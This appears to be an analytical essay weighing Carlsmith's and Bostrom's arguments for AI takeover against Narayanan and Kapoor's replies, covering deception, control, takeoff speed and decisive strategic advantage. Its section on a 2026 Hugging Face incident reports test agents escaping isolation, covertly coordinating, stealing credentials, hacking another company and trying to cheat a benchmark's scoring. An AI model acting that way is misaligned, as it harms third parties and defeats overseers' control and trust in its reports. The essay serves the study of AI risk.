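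Carlsmith might recognize a two-step version of the argument that takes capability for granted, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. Its first step is that people will deploy AI systems inclined to seek power nobody meant them to have, and its second is that those systems will gain enough of it to disempower humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about alignment would make the first step harder for them to dismiss. They would have to rest most of their case on disputing the second, and on the claim that tests and institutions can stop a system that is trying to get past them.

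## Carlsmith on alignment, deployment and correction, against the essay's replies

Narayanan and Kapoor have five replies that bear on whether people can stop such a system. They argue that unsafe systems will fail early tests, that engineers can deal with deceptive ones, that people can control a system without aligning it, that defences outside the model will limit the harm, and that markets and regulators punish unsafe products. They aimed these replies at "the superintelligence view" and not at Carlsmith. But Carlsmith had worked through a version of each one in 2021, in his chapters on alignment, deployment and correction, and he agreed with more of them than a reader of the essay would guess. ("Correction" is his word for noticing that an AI system is seeking power in unintended ways, and stopping it.)

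### Tests before trust

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to require an AI system to perform well on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If the robot takes the command literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and the owner would shut it down. They argue that a system with so little common sense would never get the chance to take over the world's resources.

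Carlsmith makes almost the same argument about robots that clean houses. If designers can't give the robots the right objectives, he expects companies to have trouble selling them, not the robots to kill large numbers of cats. He thinks even reckless developers will test a system extensively, and he doesn't expect anyone to deliberately deploy one that is blatantly misbehaving. The paperclip robot is therefore not a counterexample to his argument. Premise 3, on the difficulty of alignment, is about systems that behave well enough to look worth deploying, and premise 4 is about what some of them do afterwards.

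A system could pass its tests and still misbehave later because no tester can try every situation it will meet. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that Epic, a medical software company, made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting sepsis that a doctor had already found. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to explain why hospitals are slow to adopt complex models. It also shows that hospitals trusted a product with patients because of misleading tests.

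They have a better defence in the idea that trust grows in stages. A company can give an AI a small budget, watch what it does, and then give it a larger one. Each stage adds evidence, but each increase in responsibility also puts the system somewhere it has never been. An assistant that has handled a thousand small payments honestly hasn't shown what it would do if it could empty the account. Carlsmith adds that a capable system might recognize the difference between a test and a position of real influence. (Whether safety shown in weak systems carries over to much stronger ones is a separate problem, which matters most to Yudkowsky and Soares.)

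People might also deploy a system they have doubts about. Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees far cleverer than humans. They keep the chimps in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for designing vaccines, clean energy and military strategies. The chimps don't care about helping people, and some would seize power if that got them more food. Even if everyone knew this, the pressure to use the chimps would be enormous when the next pandemic came. A politician who refused the chimps' advice would lose to one who took it. Good test results would make the temptation stronger, because they would show how much the chimps can do.

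Competition adds to the pressure to deploy. A company that deploys a doubtful system keeps the profit, while everyone else shares the risk. Carlsmith compares this to carbon emissions, though he notes that an AI disaster could hurt the people who caused it much more directly than climate change hurts an emitter. The risk can also grow with the number of developers. If, for illustration, there are fifty and each independently has a 2% chance of deploying a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. Carlsmith points out that safety may not be independent across developers, since a good alignment method could spread to all of them. Still, a claim about how organizations usually adopt technology doesn't show that the least careful one will act safely.

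The reply about testing should lower anyone's estimate of how many flawed systems get deployed, and so the probability they assign to premise 4. It is stronger against clumsy systems than against systems that behave well because someone is testing them.

### Deception as an engineering problem

A system with long-term objectives might have a reason to pass its tests, since deployment would give it more influence. Bostrom calls its later change of behaviour the treacherous turn. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading AI models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but they regard deception as "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They argue that developers already test for deception and can look inside the system, and that progress in AI improves detection as well as deception. If developers miss something, other defences remain.

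Carlsmith thinks deception sets AI apart from nearly every other technology. Planes and nuclear plants can be dangerous, but they don't deceive people about how safe they are. His closest comparison is computer security, which Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on, but it is less reassuring than they suggest. Security engineers stop most attacks but still suffer constant breaches, and they get by because they can usually restore the data and change the passwords. The comparison is reassuring only if people could also recover from a breach by a deceptive AI, which is the subject of premise 5, on disempowerment.

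Carlsmith illustrates the problem with an experiment in simulated evolution that another writer described. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to keep digital organisms from replicating too fast. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test environment and stop replicating there. Ofria noticed this and randomized the test so that they couldn't easily recognize it. The organisms then evolved a subtler way around the test. They did the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, so some of them escaped deletion.

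Carlsmith worries that AI training could have the same effect. If developers penalize a model whenever they catch it lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would catch, since it can learn from the penalties which lies those are. Developers could avoid some of this by keeping a few of their detectors out of training and using them only for checks. Narayanan and Kapoor have this kind of engineering answer in mind, and it may work.

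But the label "engineering problem" doesn't by itself contradict premise 3. Building a safe plane was also an engineering problem, and it took decades and many crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the usefulness of looking inside a system is limited by its design and by the money spent on interpretability (research into how AI models work internally). Carlsmith doubts that developers will be forced to spend that money, because they can train and sell larger models without understanding them. He agrees that AI will help detect deception, and he expects early systems to lie about as skilfully as children. But he disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether detection will keep up once systems lie much better than children do, and neither side offers much evidence.

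### Control without alignment

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said that people can control AI without aligning it, and that doing so doesn't seem particularly hard. Carlsmith uses "alignment" more broadly than they do, so his argument doesn't have the serious gap that their point would expose in an argument that treated alignment as the only safeguard.

Carlsmith calls a system *fully* aligned if its objectives would not lead it to misbehave in any physically possible situation, and *practically* aligned if they don't lead it to misbehave in the situations it actually meets. His third premise needs only practical alignment, applied to power-seeking. Designers therefore have to give the system objectives that are safe in some range of situations and keep it within that range. The better they do one, the less they depend on the other.

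Carlsmith discusses three things people could control. The first is the system's objectives. Giving it only short-term goals, for instance, would leave it less reason to bide its time. The second is its capabilities. A system that is excellent at medical research but bad at hacking and military strategy is much less dangerous than one that is good at everything, and about as useful for curing cancer. The third is its circumstances. People could cut off options, such as an internet connection, or change the system's incentives so that it would lose more by getting caught than it could gain by misbehaving.

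Carlsmith's example of controlling circumstances is a contractor named Bob, who works for money and doesn't share his employer's goals. The employer pays him, keeps him away from the company's bank account, and relies on the law to discourage theft. This is control without alignment in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and Carlsmith lists it among the ways to make premise 3 false.

The essay's list of controls is longer and more practical than Carlsmith's. Besides the audits and access limits they take from other fields, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest having language models judge whether a proposed action is safe, making actions reversible, and building systems that pass a decision to a person when they are unsure. The list could persuade a reader that premise 3 is less likely than Carlsmith thought. But Narayanan and Kapoor are disputing how hard the problem is, and they don't supply an option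 that he overlooked.

However, some of these controls bear on other premises in Carlsmith's argument. He counts an active effort to gain power as misaligned even if it fails, so an AI that tries to copy itself to another computer and is blocked by a firewall is not practically aligned. An AI that knows about the firewall and never tries may be practically aligned. Deterring an attempt therefore counts against premise 3, while interrupting one does not affect premise 3 but makes premises 4 and 5 less likely.

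Carlsmith's main doubt about control is whether it can keep up with more capable systems. If Bob became a much better hacker, the lock on the bank account might fail without anyone noticing, and if he became better at hiding, the law might stop deterring him. Developers also have strong reasons to make their best systems more capable and more general, if only because one assistant that handles email, scheduling and travel is more convenient than three that have to coordinate. Carlsmith thinks controls may prove useful, and that people could use well-controlled systems to find methods that work on stronger ones. But he calls it "an extremely dangerous game" to manage powerful agents that would take power if they got the chance.

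Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about control because they don't expect AI to become meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI. They say this makes the control problem much more tractable. Their confidence about control therefore depends on their view of human ability, and someone who doubts that view should also doubt their confidence.

### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on downstream defences against misaligned AI, with resilience as a backup. For example, companies that sell the ingredients of a biological weapon can screen their customers, whether a person or an AI designed the weapon.

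These ideas match Carlsmith's chapter on correction, where he asks whether people would stop a deployed system once it started to seek power. Sometimes this would be easy, as when a laboratory notices that an AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. It would be much harder to get rid of an AI that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

Carlsmith lists what a power-seeking AI might want, including money, computing power, human labour, secrecy and automated factories, and treats each as an obstacle as well as an opportunity. An AI that wanted more chips might need a chip factory, which costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide. He also expects the world's defences to be much better by then than they were in 2021, partly because defenders will have AI. Downstream defences therefore strengthen a case he had already made against his own fifth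 premise. Resilience weakens the word "permanently" in that premise most, because a country that can rebuild its banks and networks after an attack has lost control only temporarily.

People would probably also learn from early failures. Carlsmith calls it a "warning shot" when a fairly weak system seeks power and people catch it. He thinks a frightening one could lead to recalls, new laws or even a worldwide ban on some kinds of AI. After all, nuclear accidents turned several countries away from nuclear power, and governments and scientists have held back from human cloning.

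But Carlsmith gives reasons not to count on this. Developers may recognize a problem and fail to solve it, or fix only the behaviour they saw. As systems become more capable, they will get better at predicting what people would catch, so warnings may become rarer even if the danger is growing, and this could look like success. Some developers may also carry on regardless. Carlsmith compares the situation to climate change, which remains unsolved even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and a consensus was forming by the 1980s. He admits that harm from AI could be much more sudden and easier to trace, which might produce a faster response.

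Carlsmith also worries that safe AI will cost more or do less than unsafe AI. People who used only safe systems to defend themselves would then face better unsafe ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI often favours defenders, who can search their own software for flaws and fix them before attackers find them. Google has added language models to the tools it uses to find bugs in open-source programs. This is a good argument about outside attackers, but it helps less when the attacker is an AI that the defender has already installed and given a password.

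Narayanan and Kapoor warn that many products built on one AI model will share its weaknesses, so they recommend competition and openly released models to make society more resilient. But they acknowledge that these measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they advise governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course. Most of their other proposals, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help whether or not superintelligent AI is a real risk. A person who finds premise 5 plausible could therefore accept nearly all of their proposals and still object to promoting competition and open models.

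### What markets punish

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that carelessness is usually bad for business, and that regulation can make it bad for business where it otherwise wouldn't be. Their main example is self-driving cars. Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber, which was notorious for its lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla faces lawsuits, and Waymo, which has been cautious, leads the industry. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety caused much of this difference. That is plausible, but four companies are a small sample, and Waymo may just have had better engineers.

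Carlsmith accepts the general point. He notes that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX had direct costs of about $20 billion, and that drug companies compete fiercely without abandoning safety. But this reply does little to weaken premise 2, which says people will have strong incentives to build and deploy systems that plan and understand their situation. That premise doesn't require anyone to want unsafe systems. Waymo won by being the most careful company at replacing the driver, which suggests that customers and investors will reward autonomy if it looks safe. Market pressure therefore works mainly against premises 3 and 4, by making visibly flawed systems less attractive to deploy.

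Narayanan and Kapoor come closer to premise 2 when they predict that safety risks will keep people from handing whole jobs over to AI. Carlsmith considers a similar arrangement, in which a company splits up its chief executive's planning. One system proposes plans, another predicts earnings, a third checks whether the plan is legal and ethical, and people do some of the steps. He thinks the parts would together still form a system that plans strategically, though the people involved could be a useful check on it. But he suspects that companies would come to see the human steps as too slow and remove them.

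Narayanan and Kapoor point out that social media turned out worse than self-driving cars. TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, companies arguably neglected safety, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference partly to how easily people can trace the harm, since anyone can see that a car has crashed but even researchers disagree about how a feed has affected its users. They expect some uses of AI to resemble self-driving cars and others to resemble social media.

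Power-seeking AI could resemble either the car example or the social media example. An AI that someone catches emptying a bank account is like a car crash, and its maker would suffer for it. An AI that slowly makes its customers dependent on it, while hiding what it is doing, is much more like a social media feed. Carlsmith's worst cases depend on people failing to notice or respond in time, so the social media example fits them better. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal for that situation is to gather evidence early and make companies disclose more, but they can't cite market forces as the safeguard.

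They also doubt that countries will race each other by neglecting safety, because an accident mostly harms the country where it happens. They compare AI accidents to those in nuclear power, which had no arms race, rather than to nuclear weapons, which did. Their reasoning makes sense for a faulty medical device or a badly driven truck, but it doesn't hold for an AI that can break into computers in another country or company.

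### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated computers and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* that it had been measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have. It had built the main model for internal research and didn't intend to release it. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet, but they found ways to leave one another messages on a shared internal service and to reach the internet through it.

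The agents broke into Hugging Face because they hoped to find solutions to the test's tasks there, and they ended up running their own code on dozens of its servers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board during the incident came from those 198.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, sent three people to investigate. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), summarized the findings under the same title. About 1,200 agents were involved over a week. Within four hours the agents had a method of cheating that worked on every task, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. OpenAI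 says the agents misunderstood how the scoring worked. Most of them already had the answer they needed, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

Narayanan and Kapoor expected single-minded agents to be more ineffective than dangerous. These agents gained nothing, so they were ineffective by their own standard, but they were still dangerous to Hugging Face.

The incident happened during testing, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think risk arises mainly when someone deploys AI, and Carlsmith's fourth premise is about deployed systems. Carlsmith defines deployment as the point where a system leaves the laboratory and gains real-world influence. He includes "unintentional deployment", in which a system breaks out of a training environment and gains influence although nobody chose to release it. The agents at Hugging Face fit that description well. He considered this a less important route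 to catastrophe than people deploying a system that looks safe, but his argument covers it. The essay's reply about testing doesn't, because it assumes that a system gets only the access that people grant it. The reply held up in another way, since the model failed a test and OpenAI locked it away, although the test also harmed another company.

### Power-seeking or poor security

Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include breaking out of a contained environment, hacking, and secretly coordinating with other AI systems, and these agents did all three. OpenAI found that some of them stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This is roughly what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, since it holds that agents with many different goals have reason to seek the same means. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe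 forbidden parts of its infrastructure had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that the training had reinforced them. One of the investigators gave a personal opinion in Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get.

Others see a failure of ordinary security. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reported that the instructions had told the model to use advanced methods of attack, and mentioned experts who thought it might not have escaped a secure testing environment. In a heading in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI said the guardrails on its public products would have recognized the behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI also said the models had no malicious intent. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, as saying that the agent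 "wasn't trying to break things".

Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on malice. He expects AI systems to seek power because it helps them achieve other goals, and in this case the agents' goal was to pass a test. Their instructions only partly explain the attack, because they told the agents to hack but did not tell them to hack Hugging Face. OpenAI published a passage in which one agent reasoned that the attack was arguably unauthorized and then gave the goal as a reason to continue. By Carlsmith's definition this was misaligned power-seeking, and it succeeded because the security was poor. OpenAI seems to agree, since it concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

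The incident gives premise 3 some support, because a leading developer produced this behaviour without intending to, and training made it more common. It doesn't show how hard the problem would be to fix, or that the model would have looked safe enough to release. It supports premise 4 only weakly, because the damage was far less than a trillion dollars and the agents were pursuing a better score, not lasting influence. It provides almost no evidence about whether companies will have strong incentives to deploy such systems, or whether the loss of human power would be a catastrophe.

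The evidence on premise 5 is mixed, though a good part of it favours Narayanan and Kapoor. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported that Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion and suspected an AI agent before it learned whose agent it was. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials the agents stole when OpenAI asked it to. Hugging Face also had to use Chinese AI models in its defence because, the newsletter Platformer explained, the Trump administration had made American companies limit the cybersecurity abilities of their models before releasing them. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that such restrictions would leave defenders without the tools they need. Still, Hugging Face's defences limited the attack but did not prevent it.

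### The warnings and the pauses

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier, but it missed some warning signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team noticed activity on the message board and saw that the agents had internet access they weren't supposed to have. When the shared service broke down in early July, the security staff who repaired it didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. They removed exposed passwords, closed one route and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. OpenAI then restarted the tests, and by July 8 the agents had built a new board.

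Carlsmith had warned about repairs like this one, which correct the behaviour people noticed but not the objectives behind it. The agents in this case weren't hiding very well, since their messages were on OpenAI's own service, and a more careful group would have been harder to catch.

The response after July was much stronger. OpenAI locked away the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), delayed its most advanced training runs, and promised stricter isolation and more monitoring. It called the incident a "warning shot" and said it would slow the growth of its models' capabilities when its safeguards needed time to catch up. These pauses are evidence for the kind of correction Carlsmith hoped for and Narayanan and Kapoor expect. They delayed a company's work in a competitive industry, and they followed an incident that did far less damage than the disasters in premise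 4.

However, they are evidence of how one company reacted to a failure that had become public. A pause at OpenAI doesn't slow anyone else, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. OpenAI also can't show that the problem is fixed. It chose the week that the outside investigators examined. The Decoder reported that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data. For a still more thorough investigation, they would remove parts of that data to see which ones had caused the behaviour. Without such work, outsiders can't tell whether the next model has different objectives or has only lost access to the message board.

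## Bostrom's argument from decisive strategic advantage

Carlsmith's argument covers a takeover by one AI or by thousands, and it doesn't depend on how quickly AI improves. Nick Bostrom's argument depends a great deal on speed, and on one project getting far ahead of the rest. Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, made it in his book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). He spread it over roughly the fourth to the eighth chapters and never set it out as a numbered list. In order, his main claims are:

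1. AI that far exceeds people in almost every area is a serious possibility this century.
2. The *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI, will probably take years at most, and might take days.
3. If it is that quick, the AI of the leading project may gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for complete world domination.
4. A superintelligent AI would have the skills to use such a lead. Bostrom calls these skills superpowers.
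5. It could then form a *singleton*, a single decision-maker that no rival can challenge.
6. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This is the *orthogonality thesis*.
7. Many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. This is the *instrumental convergence thesis*.
8. An existential catastrophe is therefore a plausible default outcome.

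Bostrom hedged nearly all of this. Miles Brundage, who works on AI policy, quoted several of the qualifications in his review of the book, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*. Bostrom gave human-level AI only "a fairly sizeable chance of being developed by mid-century". He thought superintelligence might follow fairly soon, with results that could be extremely good or as bad as extinction, and he wrote in the preface that he expected to have made many mistakes. The word "default" is also a qualification, since it describes what he feared would happen if nobody took great care over the AI's goals. Much of the rest of the book is about how to take that care.

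### Which claims carry the argument

Bostrom didn't number his premises, so his readers have to choose them, and they choose differently. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, drew a map of the argument in which the claim that an AI would take over rests on superpowers, orthogonality and instrumental convergence. None of these requires the AI to be first or to have no rivals. Betz used the chapter on decisive strategic advantage only as part of the case that superintelligence is a serious possibility.

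A version closer to the wording of Bostrom's eighth chapter bases the AI's power on its lead, whereas Betz's version bases it on superpowers. In this version, the first superintelligence may be able to shape the future because it is first, it could easily have goals unlike any human's, and it would probably have reason to acquire resources without limit. Two further premises are that human bodies contain useful material and that people need many other resources to survive. An AI that wanted all of these for something else could cause human extinction without being hostile to people.

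In a longer version of the argument, the AI goes on to capture most of the matter and energy in the reachable universe and spends it on something people don't value. Bostrom estimated that these resources could support the equivalent of 10^58 human lives run as computer emulations, according to *Superintelligence 8*, the notes of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. The catastrophe in this version is mainly the loss of that future, so the outcome would still be catastrophic even if a small human population survived.

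The versions also differ in the strength of their claims. Betz writes that the superintelligence is "likely" to bring Earth's resources under its control, whereas in the version based on the lead, the claim is only that it could have the power and a reason to do so. The version about space usually includes "likely" at every step, which is a stronger claim than Bostrom makes in chapter 8.

The lead seems to belong among the premises, because an AI with superpowers might still face other AIs with the same superpowers, or a government that has several of them, and then it couldn't do as it liked. If Betz is right to leave the lead out, Narayanan and Kapoor's diagram loses little by omitting it too. Otherwise, the diagram is missing the part of the argument that explains why nobody could resist.

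### How quickly AI might pass human level

Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. He models its speed with a fraction:

rate of growth in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and *recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects optimization power to rise around human level, because success would attract money and talent. It would rise further after what he calls the crossover, the point at which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do. He thinks recalcitrance could be low for a while, because an AI that had just learned to read well could read everything on the internet, and its owners could buy it many times more hardware.

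The result depends heavily on how recalcitrance behaves. Suppose an AI does all the research on itself, so that optimization power grows in proportion to its intelligence, and its initial pace would double its intelligence in a month.

- If recalcitrance stays constant, the AI becomes a thousand times more intelligent in ten months.
- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the same improvement takes 120 years, because the problems get harder exactly as fast as the AI gets better at solving them.
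- If recalcitrance rises with the square of intelligence, it takes about 60,000 years.

Slow, moderate and fast takeoffs all start at the same speed, so someone who watched only the first week could hardly tell them apart. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, but he wrote that a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded".

Brundage collected three objections to the idea of an explosion in intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson thinks "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no one place to improve it, and no single project could improve much faster than the rest of the world. Katja Grace, who ran the reading group, checked whether technologies advance faster when people spend more on them and found surprisingly little evidence of it. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suggested that AI might run into a wall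 of growing complexity that also limits human brains. (Bengio has since become one of the best-known people warning about AI, so his old doubts about this mechanism shouldn't be taken for a lack of concern.)

Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff. They don't use Bostrom's fraction, but in several arguments they effectively claim that recalcitrance is high. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced better data, but that took more than two decades because every round put people at risk. Drug testing and economic policy also require experiments on people, and societies limit how fast anyone can run them. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that the number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, while one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of a decade. In Bostrom's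 terms, optimization power has grown a great deal without an obvious increase in new ideas.

The comparison with cars is convincing for skills that an AI has to practise on roads or patients. It is less convincing for programming or finding flaws in software, since a computer can generate the exercises and check the answers. A takeoff could therefore begin quickly in those areas and be slowed by the need for real-world practice only later, when the AI already had some dangerous abilities.

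### The lead and the length of the takeoff

In his third claim, Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff with the leading project's head start. If two projects follow the same path six months apart and the takeoff lasts three weeks, the leader finishes more than five months before its rival begins. If the takeoff lasts ten years, the rival is nine and a half years into its own when the leader finishes.

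The same logic applies to the gap in capability. If capability doubles at a steady rate, the ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's is 2 raised to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time. With a six-month lead, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, 64 times as capable if it doubles every month, and about 67 million times as capable if it doubles every week.

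Real projects wouldn't follow the same path so closely. Spies, published papers and employees who change jobs would help the rival catch up, and a careful leader might slow down to test its system. But the leader could also use its AI to sabotage the rival. Several weaker projects could combine against the strongest, though countries don't reliably unite against a powerful neighbour.

In recent years, AI companies have repeatedly overtaken one another's best public models. This is weak evidence against a decisive lead, because public rankings don't show what a company is testing privately, and they measure capability instead of power. Bostrom's argument also doesn't require the leader to stay ahead for long. A one-month lead, though short for competing products, would be very long if the takeoff lasted three days. The frequent changes do show that no company has yet been able to use a good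 model to get permanently ahead of its rivals, but Bostrom wouldn't expect that to happen before the crossover.

It is also unclear how big a lead would have to be. A discussion hosted by Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, included an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even this would leave the team with only a modest share of world output. (It comes to $10 trillion, about an eighth of the total at the time.) With a 1,000-fold increase the team would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and he thought governments would be more likely to confiscate a successful AI company's assets than to let it steal theirs. Another reader objected that a project wouldn't need half the economy if it could target the right part,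 such as the armies of the northern hemisphere.

Christiano nevertheless agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability would give someone a decisive strategic advantage, particularly if it surprised everyone else. People who disagree about most of the rest of the argument could also accept this. Without rapid change, Christiano saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

The same discussion cited the conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires by a few hundred Spaniards in the sixteenth century, which suggest that a small group with superior technology can defeat millions. Critics answered that local rebels had joined the Spaniards, making their side far larger than a few hundred, and that disease had also contributed greatly to the conquests. Years later Daniel Kokotajlo, who went on to lead the AI Futures Project, added that an AI could find allies too. He imagined a world war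 in which an AI advised one human faction and somehow ended up in charge.

The other comparison is the American nuclear monopoly after 1945, which the United States didn't use to take over the world. One reader doubted that it could have, since the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry. Another recalled Bostrom's explanation that governments are averse to risk. A country would probably refuse a 50-50 gamble between world domination and destruction, but an AI that cared only about the size of the prize might accept it.

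### Superpowers, and two predictions about people

In Bostrom's argument, an AI turns a lead in intelligence into power through six superpowers: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. An AI with even a few of these could presumably get the others, for instance by earning money to pay researchers. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to this part of the book, complaining that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power (quoted in *Superintelligence 8*).

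Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar objection when they distinguish capability from power. The objection is only partly fair to Bostrom, since he describes how an AI might get from capability to power. Narayanan and Kapoor also go further than Davis and make two predictions relevant to strategy and social manipulation.

The first concerns forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, where "AI as Normal Technology" says AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams of humans and especially those with simple automated tools. The paper calls the limit that chance sets on any forecaster's accuracy the *irreducible error*.

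The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, shows how this would work. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 70% and has an expected score of 0.21. A forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.22, and a forecast of 50% gets 0.25. A human who is off by ten points therefore does only 0.01 worse than a perfect forecaster, and no amount of intelligence can bring the expected score below 0.21.

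But the limit depends on what the forecaster knows. A newspaper reader might give a candidate a 70% chance of winning an election, while someone with every local poll and every candidate's private messages might give 95%. An AI that could collect and read more would face a lower limit than people do. A small edge can also be worth a lot if an AI uses it a million times, as a trader would. So the prediction could be true of any one election and still understate the value of better forecasting.

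A fair test would put AI against *teams* of trained forecasters on geopolitical questions. An AI that beats the average amateur, or wins a tournament full of questions about share prices and sports, doesn't refute the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor admit they don't know how much to allow for known human weaknesses, such as overconfidence. This gives them some room to call a defeat minor, so it would help to set the margin before the test.

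The second prediction covers only persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". Narayanan and Kapoor criticize a study that tested whether language models could change people's beliefs or persuade them to give a £20 bonus to charity. They say that changing one's opinion requires no sacrifice and that people often give to charity voluntarily. An AI could therefore win every debate and outdo professional fundraisers without disproving the prediction. To do that, it would have to talk people into something that clearly harms them, which is hard to test ethically when the stakes are large.

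So the prediction is difficult to refute, and for the same reason it gives limited comfort. A power-seeking AI doesn't have to make people act against their interests. It could pay a technician well for a password, or give a politician advice that wins elections. Both would gain, while everybody else would be worse off. Bostrom's superpower of social manipulation includes this kind of influence, which the prediction leaves out. Narayanan and Kapoor also count limited patience among the human weaknesses they call minor, but it may not be minor when one AI can hold a million conversations at once without tiring.

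Even if both predictions are right, four superpowers are left, among them the hacking and research that were enough for Carlsmith's first premise.

### Goals that intelligence doesn't fix

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal, so a very intelligent AI wouldn't necessarily be wise enough to be kind. He treats intelligence as skill at achieving goals, and this skill doesn't determine which goals an agent has. Brundage imagines an agent as intelligent as Einstein whose only aim is to count the blades of grass in a yard. That would be very odd in a person, but it isn't contradictory. Bostrom's thesis doesn't cover which goals are likely, and an AI with kind goals is also possible.

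The danger comes from instrumental convergence, the idea that some means would help with a great many goals. Bostrom lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, better technology and more resources. The grass-counter has a reason to avoid destruction, which would end its counting, and to stop people from changing its goal.

*Superintelligence 12*, from the same reading group, quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's attack on this picture. Pinker complained that people who fear AI project the psychology of an aggressive male onto intelligence, when "being smart is not the same as wanting something". This is very nearly the orthogonality thesis, so Pinker and Bostrom agree on that point. But Pinker thinks an urge to dominate comes from natural selection and needn't appear in a machine, while Bostrom thinks a machine could seek control without such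 an urge, just because control is useful.

A better objection is that Bostrom needs "intelligence" to mean different things at different stages of his argument. For the superpowers, an intelligent AI has to be good at nearly everything people can do. For the takeoff, its intelligence has to be a single quantity that can drive its own growth. For orthogonality, it only has to be good at prediction and planning. But an AI that was good at nearly everything people can do could also reflect on whether its aims were worth having, and it might then give up a trivial one such as counting blades of grass.

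This objection, like Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about the word "intelligence", weakens the case for a takeoff more than the case for orthogonality. A person can fully understand a moral argument and remain unmoved by it, and many clever people have had terrible aims. An AI might also improve at several separate skills at once without any single quantity behind them, although the simple fraction would then no longer describe its improvement.

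### The paperclip maximizer

Bostrom's best-known example is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI gathers resources because they let it make more paperclips, and it eventually uses up everything people need to live. The example is meant to represent any goal that seems harmless, and it combines orthogonality with instrumental convergence.

Narayanan and Kapoor retell the paperclip-maximizer story accurately, including the AI's realization that power would help it reach its goal. But they then describe the fear as being that AI systems "might catastrophically misinterpret commands". They reply only to that fear, with the example of a robot that steals paperclips and fails early tests because it lacks common sense.

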